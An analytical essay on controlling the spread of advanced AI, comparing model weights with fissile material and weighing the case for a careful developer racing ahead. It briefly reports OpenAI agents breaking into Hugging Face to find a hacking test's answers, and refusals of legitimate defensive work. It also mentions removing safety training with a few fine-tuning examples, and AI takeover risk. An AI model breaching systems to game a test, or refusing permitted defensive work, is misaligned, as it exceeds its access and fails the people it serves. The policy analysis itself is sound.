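Controls on chips make it harder to train a dangerous model. They do much less about a model that is already trained, because anyone who obtains the weights can skip the training. Fissile material offers a similar shortcut, since a thief with highly enriched uranium doesn't need centrifuges. Whether governments could guard weights as they guard uranium depends partly on what weights correspond to in a nuclear weapon.

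### The bomb, its design or its fuel

Model weights resemble the bomb itself in being a finished product, but they can be used repeatedly without getting worse, and their owner can give away any number of copies and still have the original. A bomb can be used only once, and a state that gives one away has one fewer.

Model weights are more like a design in that respect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second could move the file in a little over 13 minutes, and it would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

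Someone with a bomb design still has to get the fissile material, which is the hardest part. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years, but without plutonium they were hardly closer to having a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights is much better off, because the most expensive part of the work is already done.

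This makes fuel the best match on cost, because both weights and fuel come out of a long industrial process that few can afford. It is a poor match for accounting, because stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, while copying a file leaves no material unaccounted for. A bomb also uses up its fuel, so 50 kg of stolen uranium-235 makes about two bombs, while a thief can run a stolen file on every chip they can find.

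Model weights are expensive to produce, like fissile material, but easy to copy, like a weapon design. Governments can withhold weights, as they can withhold chips, but only until the first copy gets out, so nearly all the protection has to come before then.

### What limits the holder of a copy

A copy is useless without chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte model would fill 13 of them. In practice a thief would probably use 16, which is two standard servers. Those two servers can serve many users at once, but a thief who wanted a thousand such pairs to run a large research programme or compete with the developer would need 16,000 chips. Chip controls would make it harder to obtain that many, but they would hardly affect a terrorist who wanted help with one project and could rent two servers.

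This limit is also weakening. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers now publish small models, and compressed versions of larger ones, that run on consumer hardware.

Weights don't decay, but they do go out of date. A thief gets the model as it was on one day, and needs chips and know-how to improve it while its developer moves on to the next. That matters a great deal to a state that wants to overtake the United States. It matters less for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus will still be able to do so in ten years. (Hacking is a partial exception, since defenders will by then have fixed many of the flaws that an old model can find.)

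### Theft

There are few known thefts of an advanced model's weights, the Reuters journalist Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The article covers letters that Ro Khanna wrote at the end of September 2026, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about attempts to steal their weights and about their defences. Khanna wrote that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead with a click. This overstates the effect, since China would still need the chips to use the model at scale and the skill to build its successor, but a theft would save China an enormous amount of work.

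A month later there was an actual case, though the details are unclear. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open-weight models for its customers, suffered two break-ins in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first on a criminal group seeking money. In the second, intruders reached Fireworks through a cloud provider that hosted some of its machines. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the second break-in affected model weights, while Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". It isn't clear whose weights they were. Some may have been files that anyone could download, and the ones worth stealing would be versions that customers had adapted with their own data.

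Comparing how a thief could reach model weights and fissile material is more informative than comparing what the thief would steal. Plutonium can stay in a vault for years, but a commercial model has to be kept on connected machines in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies, because customers use it all day.

Nuclear sites rely on guards, vaults and rules that nobody may handle the material alone, and most of this carries over to weights quite well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report of 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides a scale for judging it:

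| Security level | Whom the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The best state hackers, when the theft is a top priority |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

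Developers claim much less than that for their own security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new protections were meant to stop thieves such as criminal gangs and terrorists, but not determined states or sophisticated insiders. This is roughly RAND's third level, except that RAND's level includes insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but does not claim that the company has reached them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers it unlikely that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state. Khanna's question about the companies' defences was a good one, because outsiders have to take their claims largely on trust.

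One of Anthropic's security measures is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which makes such a large file slow to steal. If the limit were 10 megabits a second, copying out a terabyte would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes, and somebody might notice in that time. Customers would not notice the limit, because text answers are tiny.

### Open release

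No one needs to steal a model's weights if its developer releases them publicly. The leading example in 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, by Moonshot's own assessment, K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

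American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that use of these models was already widespread in the American economy and that much of it was hard to track. If Congress has trouble finding models that law-abiding companies use at home, inspectors would have little chance of finding one that somebody wanted to hide.

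This is also why nobody can recall a released model. Governments have recalled bomb material, as in 1994, when the United States bought about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee, leaving Kazakhstan without it. A developer that regrets a release can take down its download page, but it doesn't know who has copies, and it can't tell whether somebody who deletes one has kept another. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Users also alter the models they download and publish the results. By 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million models. A government could order the big websites to remove a dangerous model, but that would deter few people other than casual users.

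A developer's safeguards can also be removed once a model's weights are released. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He notes that the attack also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI let customers train it further, and he concludes that restricting open weights leaves the real weakness in place. This underrates the control a developer keeps over a closed model. OpenAI can inspect what customers do to a model on its own servers, and can stop letting them train it. Similarly, CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported users who had worked with Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Moonshot could not have done this to someone running K3 on their own hardware.

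The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from giving their weapons to anyone, and the AI counterpart would be a ban on open release of models above a set level of danger. The ban would have to bind China, but the House committees believe that China's government backs open release to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Even the American rule on exporting weights, since abolished, exempted open-weight models. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese open models, which would mean more open models.

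### The case for open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that attackers would have advanced AI in any case, and that defenders needed models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* adds that OpenAI signed too; Anthropic did not. Many of the signatories have money at stake, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models.

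Their best evidence came the same month, when OpenAI's agents, running on a closed American model, broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. According to Fortune (2026), the company first tried Anthropic's closed models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards mistook it for an attack. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

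This is a strong argument that defenders need models that will do the work, but a somewhat weaker one that everybody must be able to download them. Anthropic could have given Hugging Face a less restricted version after checking who was asking. But checks take time, and a company dealing with a break-in may not want to send its files to an outsider.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model. Will DePue examined the weights of Chinese models and found signs that they had been trained on restricted chips. The House committees worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and researchers are more likely to find such behaviour if they can examine the weights.

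Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned with smaller states. He cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. A country without such chips can't train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one, adapt it to its own languages and institutions, and keep its citizens' data at home. Without open weights, it would have to rent access to a model from a foreign company that could cut it off.

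Gomes also argues that restrictions push people toward channels that nobody supervises. His evidence is mostly about other things, such as chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people get around rules, but it doesn't show that closing the weights of the most dangerous models would make anyone less safe. Gomes wants to make openness safer with chips that can prove what they are running, under an international body somewhat like the IAEA. His plan would depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet, and it wouldn't cover the chips people already own.

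The case for open weights seems strong for most of today's models. It is much weaker for a model that could help a small group kill a great many people, because defenders can't patch the human body the way they patch software, and because developers can correct a mistaken refusal to release weights but not a mistaken release.

### Distillation

A developer can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models.

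*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, contains the most detailed public accusation. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared pools of premium accounts and hid the source of their requests by using resellers known as "transfer stations". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason.

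The general accusation is plausible, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made it separately, but some of the details need care. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was out by then. One of Moonshot's alleged sources, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the advisory cites billions of tokens, and a leading model trains on about a thousand times as many. Good answers are far more useful per word than ordinary text, especially late in training, so distillation may well save a follower months of work, but it does not replace the rest of the training.

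The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

Nuclear controls have no real counterpart to this, because nobody can learn to make plutonium by buying electricity from a reactor. The closest equivalent is exporters' duty to know their customers. The agencies recommend identity checks and suggest watching for accounts that run day and night. Developers could then secretly send suspects to a weaker model or subtly alter the answers they receive. But a safety researcher who runs thousands of automated tests might look much like a distiller, and would then unknowingly publish inaccurate results.

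A developer can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, but this protection is easy to lose. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and then built Fable to give the public some of the same abilities. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable. If they are right, some of the abilities Anthropic had held back may have reached, without anyone stealing the weights, a model that anyone can download.

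### Rediscovery

A rival may also work out the method independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and an account of how it was trained, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems whose solutions a computer could check. Moonshot described a similar approach the same week. The accusations of distillation weaken R1 as an example of independent discovery, but two companies are unlikely to have reached the same idea within days of each other unless it was fairly easy to find. OpenAI had already revealed the most useful fact, that such a model could be built, as the United States did for the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

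Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of those advances with fewer than eight H100 chips. The corresponding total computation is around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s would finish in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

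Larger clusters still matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable advances show their full benefit only at scale. A hidden group limited to a small cluster could therefore come up with plenty of ideas but would have trouble telling which would work on a larger one.

Nuclear know-how has leaked in much the same way. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The buyers needed years to build and run their plants, which gave inspectors and spies time to notice. An AI developer who learns a better training method, by contrast, can use it in the next training run.

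### Secrecy by law

The United States has tried to control nuclear ideas directly. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scher mentions the rule as a precedent for keeping AI methods from spreading, along with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government stop the publication of patent applications that bear on national security. He is writing about an international halt to superintelligence development, under which researchers in sensitive areas might have to submit their work for review before publishing it.

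The record of the nuclear secrecy rule is not very encouraging. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional. Secrecy probably slowed some countries down, but the shortage of fissile material did more. Once chips are good enough, no similar shortage limits the use of AI ideas.

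AI secrets are also harder to keep. Soviet spies sent home thousands of pages about the bomb, but an important training idea might fit on one page, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Scher concedes that restricting ideas would delay a secret project but give no continuing assurance that it had stalled. He is more hopeful about deterrence, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do frontier research. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Penalties would be less reassuring if AI systems came to do most of the research, since prison wouldn't deter them and they are easy to copy.

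These powers could seriously harm safety research. Scher himself warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Even an honest censor would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research. For example, a born-secret rule might have classified the technique of training models on human judgments of their answers, which researchers concerned with safety helped develop and which also made chatbots good enough to sell.

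Governments had a similar problem when they tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that they would need licences to share information about the flaws they were trying to fix, but the group didn't add exemptions for them until 2017.

Secrecy also prevents outside review. The physicists who calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the air had nobody outside the project to check their work, and an AI company that classified its safety research would have the same problem. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping training methods private while publishing tests, failures and safety techniques. But the companies would be deciding what counts as safety, and a description of how a model fails can show other people how to make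 it fail.

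## The argument that a careful developer should get there first

Chip controls, guarded weights and secrecy can delay the spread of dangerous AI, but none of them looks able to stop it for good. Supporters of getting there first start from that, and their argument has six premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
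4. By taking part, we add less danger than our care removes.
5. We can spend our lead on making AI safe.
6. Once ahead, we can limit what the others do.

Premises 5 and 6 matter mainly to a developer that wins. The other four have to hold before it makes sense to enter the race.

### The company version

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI (the email is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015.

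OpenAI formally adopted this argument in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise follows from the argument, since a developer that races only because its rivals are careless has no reason to race a careful one.

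Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, left the company and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their somewhat different reason for building frontier models was that safety research needs them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or change its training also need more than a customer's access. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of it. Anthropic concedes that this is "a difficult trade-off", because such research could speed up development of the technology Anthropic is worried about.

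Anthropic still holds this view. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its document on how its models should behave, describes the company's work as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

Neither statement requires Anthropic to win. In a weaker version of the argument, a careful developer only has to stay near the front, where it can do useful research, set an example and get lawmakers to listen. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it wants to show policymakers a practical way to manage AI risks across the industry. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company about what it has to get right, treats keeping up with capabilities as an early task, because safety work depends on access to frontier technology. This version hardly needs premises 5 and 6, but it relies more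 on premise 4, because a company that never wins has to do all its good through influence and research.

### The national version

In the national version, the careful developer is a country or an alliance. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries for as long as it could. The coalition would use its AI to gain military superiority and would share the AI's benefits with countries that joined, until even its main adversaries were better off giving up the contest. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Altman for a similar view and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

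The word "careful" means different things in the two versions of the argument. A careful company is less likely to lose control of its AI, while a careful country is less likely to use its AI to oppress people. A democracy could easily be less likely than a dictatorship to oppress people with AI but no less likely to lose control of it, especially if it was in a hurry.

Amodei thinks democracies could misuse AI too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He is wary of swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers, and worries that too few people would have "fingers on the button". But he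 also favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder, and an autocracy that read this would have another reason to race.

The two versions can also conflict. If it matters that Anthropic beats OpenAI, a national programme that speeds up every American company does not help. Chip controls fit both versions more easily because they slow China down without speeding up any American company.

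### Whether AI is coming regardless

Premise 1 is more plausible when a company says it than when a government does. Altman could not have stopped Google in 2015, and no single company can stop the others now. The American government can restrict chips, regulate training and negotiate with China, so an American president who says that AI is coming regardless is partly predicting his own decisions.

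Amodei expects little from governments because they act slowly while AI advances quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is a fair worry, but the companies set the pace that governments are failing to match.

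In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the pace was not inevitable. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but even after GPT-3 its leaders refused to pool the company's computing power to train one giant model. Meta's leaders were not interested either. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without saying exactly what it was for. Heavy investment began only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

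If Hao is right, OpenAI did much to create the race it had called unavoidable. But she shows only that large language models arrived sooner because of OpenAI. Google had the researchers, the chips and the basic design, and would probably have built such models eventually. Premise 1 is therefore plausible if the word "soon" is removed. A few extra years would not have prevented powerful AI, but safety researchers and governments could have used them.

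### Whether it matters who is first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject premise 2 for superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow an AI's goals through training rather than designing them, and so end up with goals that nobody chose. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to defeat them. Developers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would survive it. On this view, it makes no difference whether the developer is careful.

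Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* that making AI safe may be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or practically impossible. If it is impossible, Anthropic says it would collect the evidence, sound the alarm and support a halt to dangerous development. But it also warns that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, Anthropic could sound the alarm too late.

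If safety is easy, carefulness doesn't matter much either, at least for accidents. The company version of the argument holds only if safety is hard enough that a careless developer would fail and easy enough that a careful one would succeed. Anthropic says it expects its work to matter most in this case, but nobody knows whether this is the case we are in.

Even there, a careful winner would deal with only part of the danger. Besides a takeover by AI, a seizure of power by its owners and a preventive war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two slower catastrophes. Repeated disruptions could weaken society until it collapses, or people could hand over so many decisions to AI, one at a time, that they lose control. A developer that made its AI perfectly obedient would have dealt only with the takeover. The developer might help with the other dangers, but they depend mostly on governments, rivals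 and customers.

### Whether the developer really is more careful

OpenAI's founders thought DeepMind was the danger. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as writing in 2016, "If they win, it will be really bad news." He feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". In 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared this fear, but that the structure he wanted for OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself. Musk left the following year and later founded xAI. Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever to found Safe Superintelligence.

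People who distrusted an existing developer have therefore created several new ones. At most one of them can be the most careful, and a developer's confidence in its own care is poor evidence, because its rivals feel the same confidence. In his notes on *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak complains that *Core views on AI safety* does not discuss incentives. He thinks that the company's founders, funders and employees will all have strong reasons to speed up, and that Anthropic should explain to its readers why they won't.

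OpenAI's history supports him. According to emails OpenAI has published, Altman planned in November 2015 for its bylaws to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The dispute showed how little power the board had when staff and investors opposed it, though it was not about a dangerous release.

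OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that two other safeguards aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It had promised to assist a careful rival and had capped investors' returns. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, did not find the promise in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026.

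Those principles do include a different commitment. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". A joint pause would do more good than one company stepping aside. But Altman names no condition that would start one, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its commitment. The 2018 promise was also vague, since OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as careful, but it at least suggested a condition for acting. By 2026 that condition no longer seemed remote, because Amodei had written that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive that year.

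(Critics also point to OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" has gone, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the deletion to 2024. This is weaker evidence, because a company can keep the word and ignore it. A better example is the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised to a team working on the control of superintelligence. According to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, the team never got it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.)

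Anthropic has loosened its pledge to pause too, but it has kept another commitment despite serious consequences. In February 2026 it refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. Desmarais reports that the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War. So a developer can sometimes keep its commitments under pressure, but the government still got its AI from a competitor. The Manhattan Project's scientists, who built the bomb out of fear of Germany, had even less say over its use.

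### Whether taking part adds more danger than it removes

Premise 4 is easiest to examine with numbers, though nobody knows the right ones and those below are only illustrations. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent if one of the existing developers wins and 15 per cent if the careful newcomer does. The newcomer wins a quarter of the time. If its entry changed nothing else, the total risk would be:

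0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%

By halving the risk in a quarter of cases, the newcomer would cut the total risk by 3.75 percentage points, from 30 to 26.25 per cent, if the other developers' risk stayed the same. But its entry may also make the others more dangerous, for instance by giving them less time for safety. If their risk rises by d percentage points, the total is 26.25 + 0.75d per cent. This is below 30 per cent only if d is less than five, so the newcomer's entry doesn't help if competition raises the others' risk to 35 per cent or more.

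In general, if the newcomer wins with probability w, c is the risk when it wins and r is the original risk from the others, entry reduces the total risk only if:

d < w(r − c) / (1 − w)

With r at 30 per cent, the most that entry can add to the others' risk is:

| Newcomer's chance of winning | If its own risk is 15% | If its own risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 5 points | 1.7 points |
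| 50% | 15 points | 5 points |

A developer that is only slightly more careful than the others, or is unlikely to win, can hardly speed the others up without doing more harm than good. If Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly right, and the risk is 95 per cent if the careful developer wins and 96 per cent if another does, a newcomer with a one-in-four chance of winning increases the overall risk if it raises the others' risk by more than a third of a percentage point.

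The calculation favours the newcomer in two ways. First, it assumes that the race does not make the newcomer less careful. If the newcomer's own risk also rises by d, the limit in the first example falls from 5 points to 3.75. Second, it treats the first success as final. If a rival with its usual 30 per cent risk built a second system soon after the newcomer succeeded, and the two risks were independent, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or about 40 per cent. The argument depends on premise 6 to rule that out.

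A newcomer can raise the others' risk by giving them less time, showing them what works, and recruiting careful people who would otherwise have restrained them. In the model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, adding a third team to a race between two makes it more dangerous. When the teams are hostile and µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, is 0.5, the risk rises by about eight percentage points if capabilities are unknown and four if they are public. The five-point limit falls between these figures. The comparison is rough because the model's overall risks are much higher than 30 per cent, but it shows that one more competitor could raise the risk enough to matter.

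The best-documented case of safety-minded people speeding up AI happened before Anthropic existed. According to Hao, Amodei thought that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it could use the lead for safety. Some colleagues suggested growing the models more gradually, but he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, and he got his way. In 2020 he and other future founders of Anthropic also helped publish the "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size. Publishing them showed competitors how to catch up, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta used GPT-3 to argue for larger models of their own.

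Anthropic was more restrained at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, so OpenAI set off the boom that autumn. Anthropic released Claude after other public models had narrowed the gap with it. It also said that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. But by April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI, and its rivals were competing directly with its models. Its products now put pressure on other developers, whatever it does to avoid speeding up research.

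Each decision to start or keep running an AI company has to be judged separately. OpenAI's founding probably added a lot of danger, if Hao is right that nobody else was ready to spend on that scale. Anthropic had more competitors when it started than OpenAI had, but fewer than it has today, and its effect is harder to judge. If it closed now, most of its staff and chips would go to other companies, so closing might not slow AI down much. Some critics answer that people would notice if a company gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars for fear of killing everyone, and that this might slow the other companies.

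### The case against a national race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest. They first grant what supporters of a race believe: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and other countries are racing or will. They start with the payoffs these beliefs suggest and then revise them. The first number in each pair is the country's own payoff and the second is its rival's:

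| | Supporters of racing | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only this country races | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the model, the payoff for a mutual race is reduced because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone is reduced because even the winner might not be able to dominate the others. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

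The risk is greater partly because a race undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or bad intentions, which are useful only if the developer can stop when a model fails. A race also gives researchers less time. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models. Supporters of Anthropic are right that researchers learn more from frontier models, but this doesn't help much if they have too little time to study them.

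Racing is never worse than restraint in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table. If the rival holds back, each yields 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race. Their claim that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only in the strict sense, because racing is no better than restraint when the rival holds back.

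Their case relies on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's. Suppose that racing would certainly make the rival race too. Racing then earns 1. Holding back earns three times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is better if that chance is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that restraint makes a rival substantially less likely to race, particularly because they see no race to AGI between states yet. They would use inspections, sanctions and perhaps carefully limited threats to make a race even less likely. They also want countries to cooperate on safety techniques and on preventing misuse, and this cooperation could start without a full treaty.

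This is a good argument against starting a race, but it is weaker against joining one, because OpenAI, Google and others are already competing and would probably not stop if Anthropic did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race regardless, and a careful company faces something close to that situation.

### The defence of Anthropic

The best defence of Anthropic starts from the fact that one company cannot choose whether the world has dangerous AI. If Anthropic adds little to the speed of a race among several strong competitors, even a modest improvement in safety could justify its presence, and it does not have to win the race to make that improvement.

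There is some evidence that a careful developer can influence its competitors. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for stronger models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. But the non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models but does not build them, had helped develop the idea. This suggests that outsiders can produce good proposals, and that it helps to have a leading developer willing to adopt them first.

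Warnings from inside the industry may also carry more weight, because a company that says its own product is dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest. Amodei wrote in an essay, described in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023." Critics suspect him of using fear to limit competition. His statement is also a little awkward for the argument, because Anthropic became a leading developer in those years, though the danger might have grown just as fast without the company.

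A company can also use its influence against regulation. In 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that New York's proposed RAISE Act could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsor replied that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. The same year, Anthropic endorsed a California law on transparency at frontier developers. The weaker version of the argument depends on Anthropic having a clearly good record on legislation, and its record is mixed.

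Some critics think that no calculation of risks can justify building something with a sizeable chance of killing everyone. They think it is wrong in the way that murder is wrong, and that nobody may kill a person just because someone else was about to. Defenders reply that the comparison fails if restraint saves no one, and that few people would ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. The critics answer that every developer can make this excuse, so a rule that allows it would restrain nobody.

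That is a strong reason for governments to apply one rule to all developers, and less clearly a reason for any single developer to quit. But it does mean that a company that takes part only because the others will not stop has a duty to say publicly that it would stop if they did, and to press governments to make that possible.

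## Whether a lead leaves time for safety work

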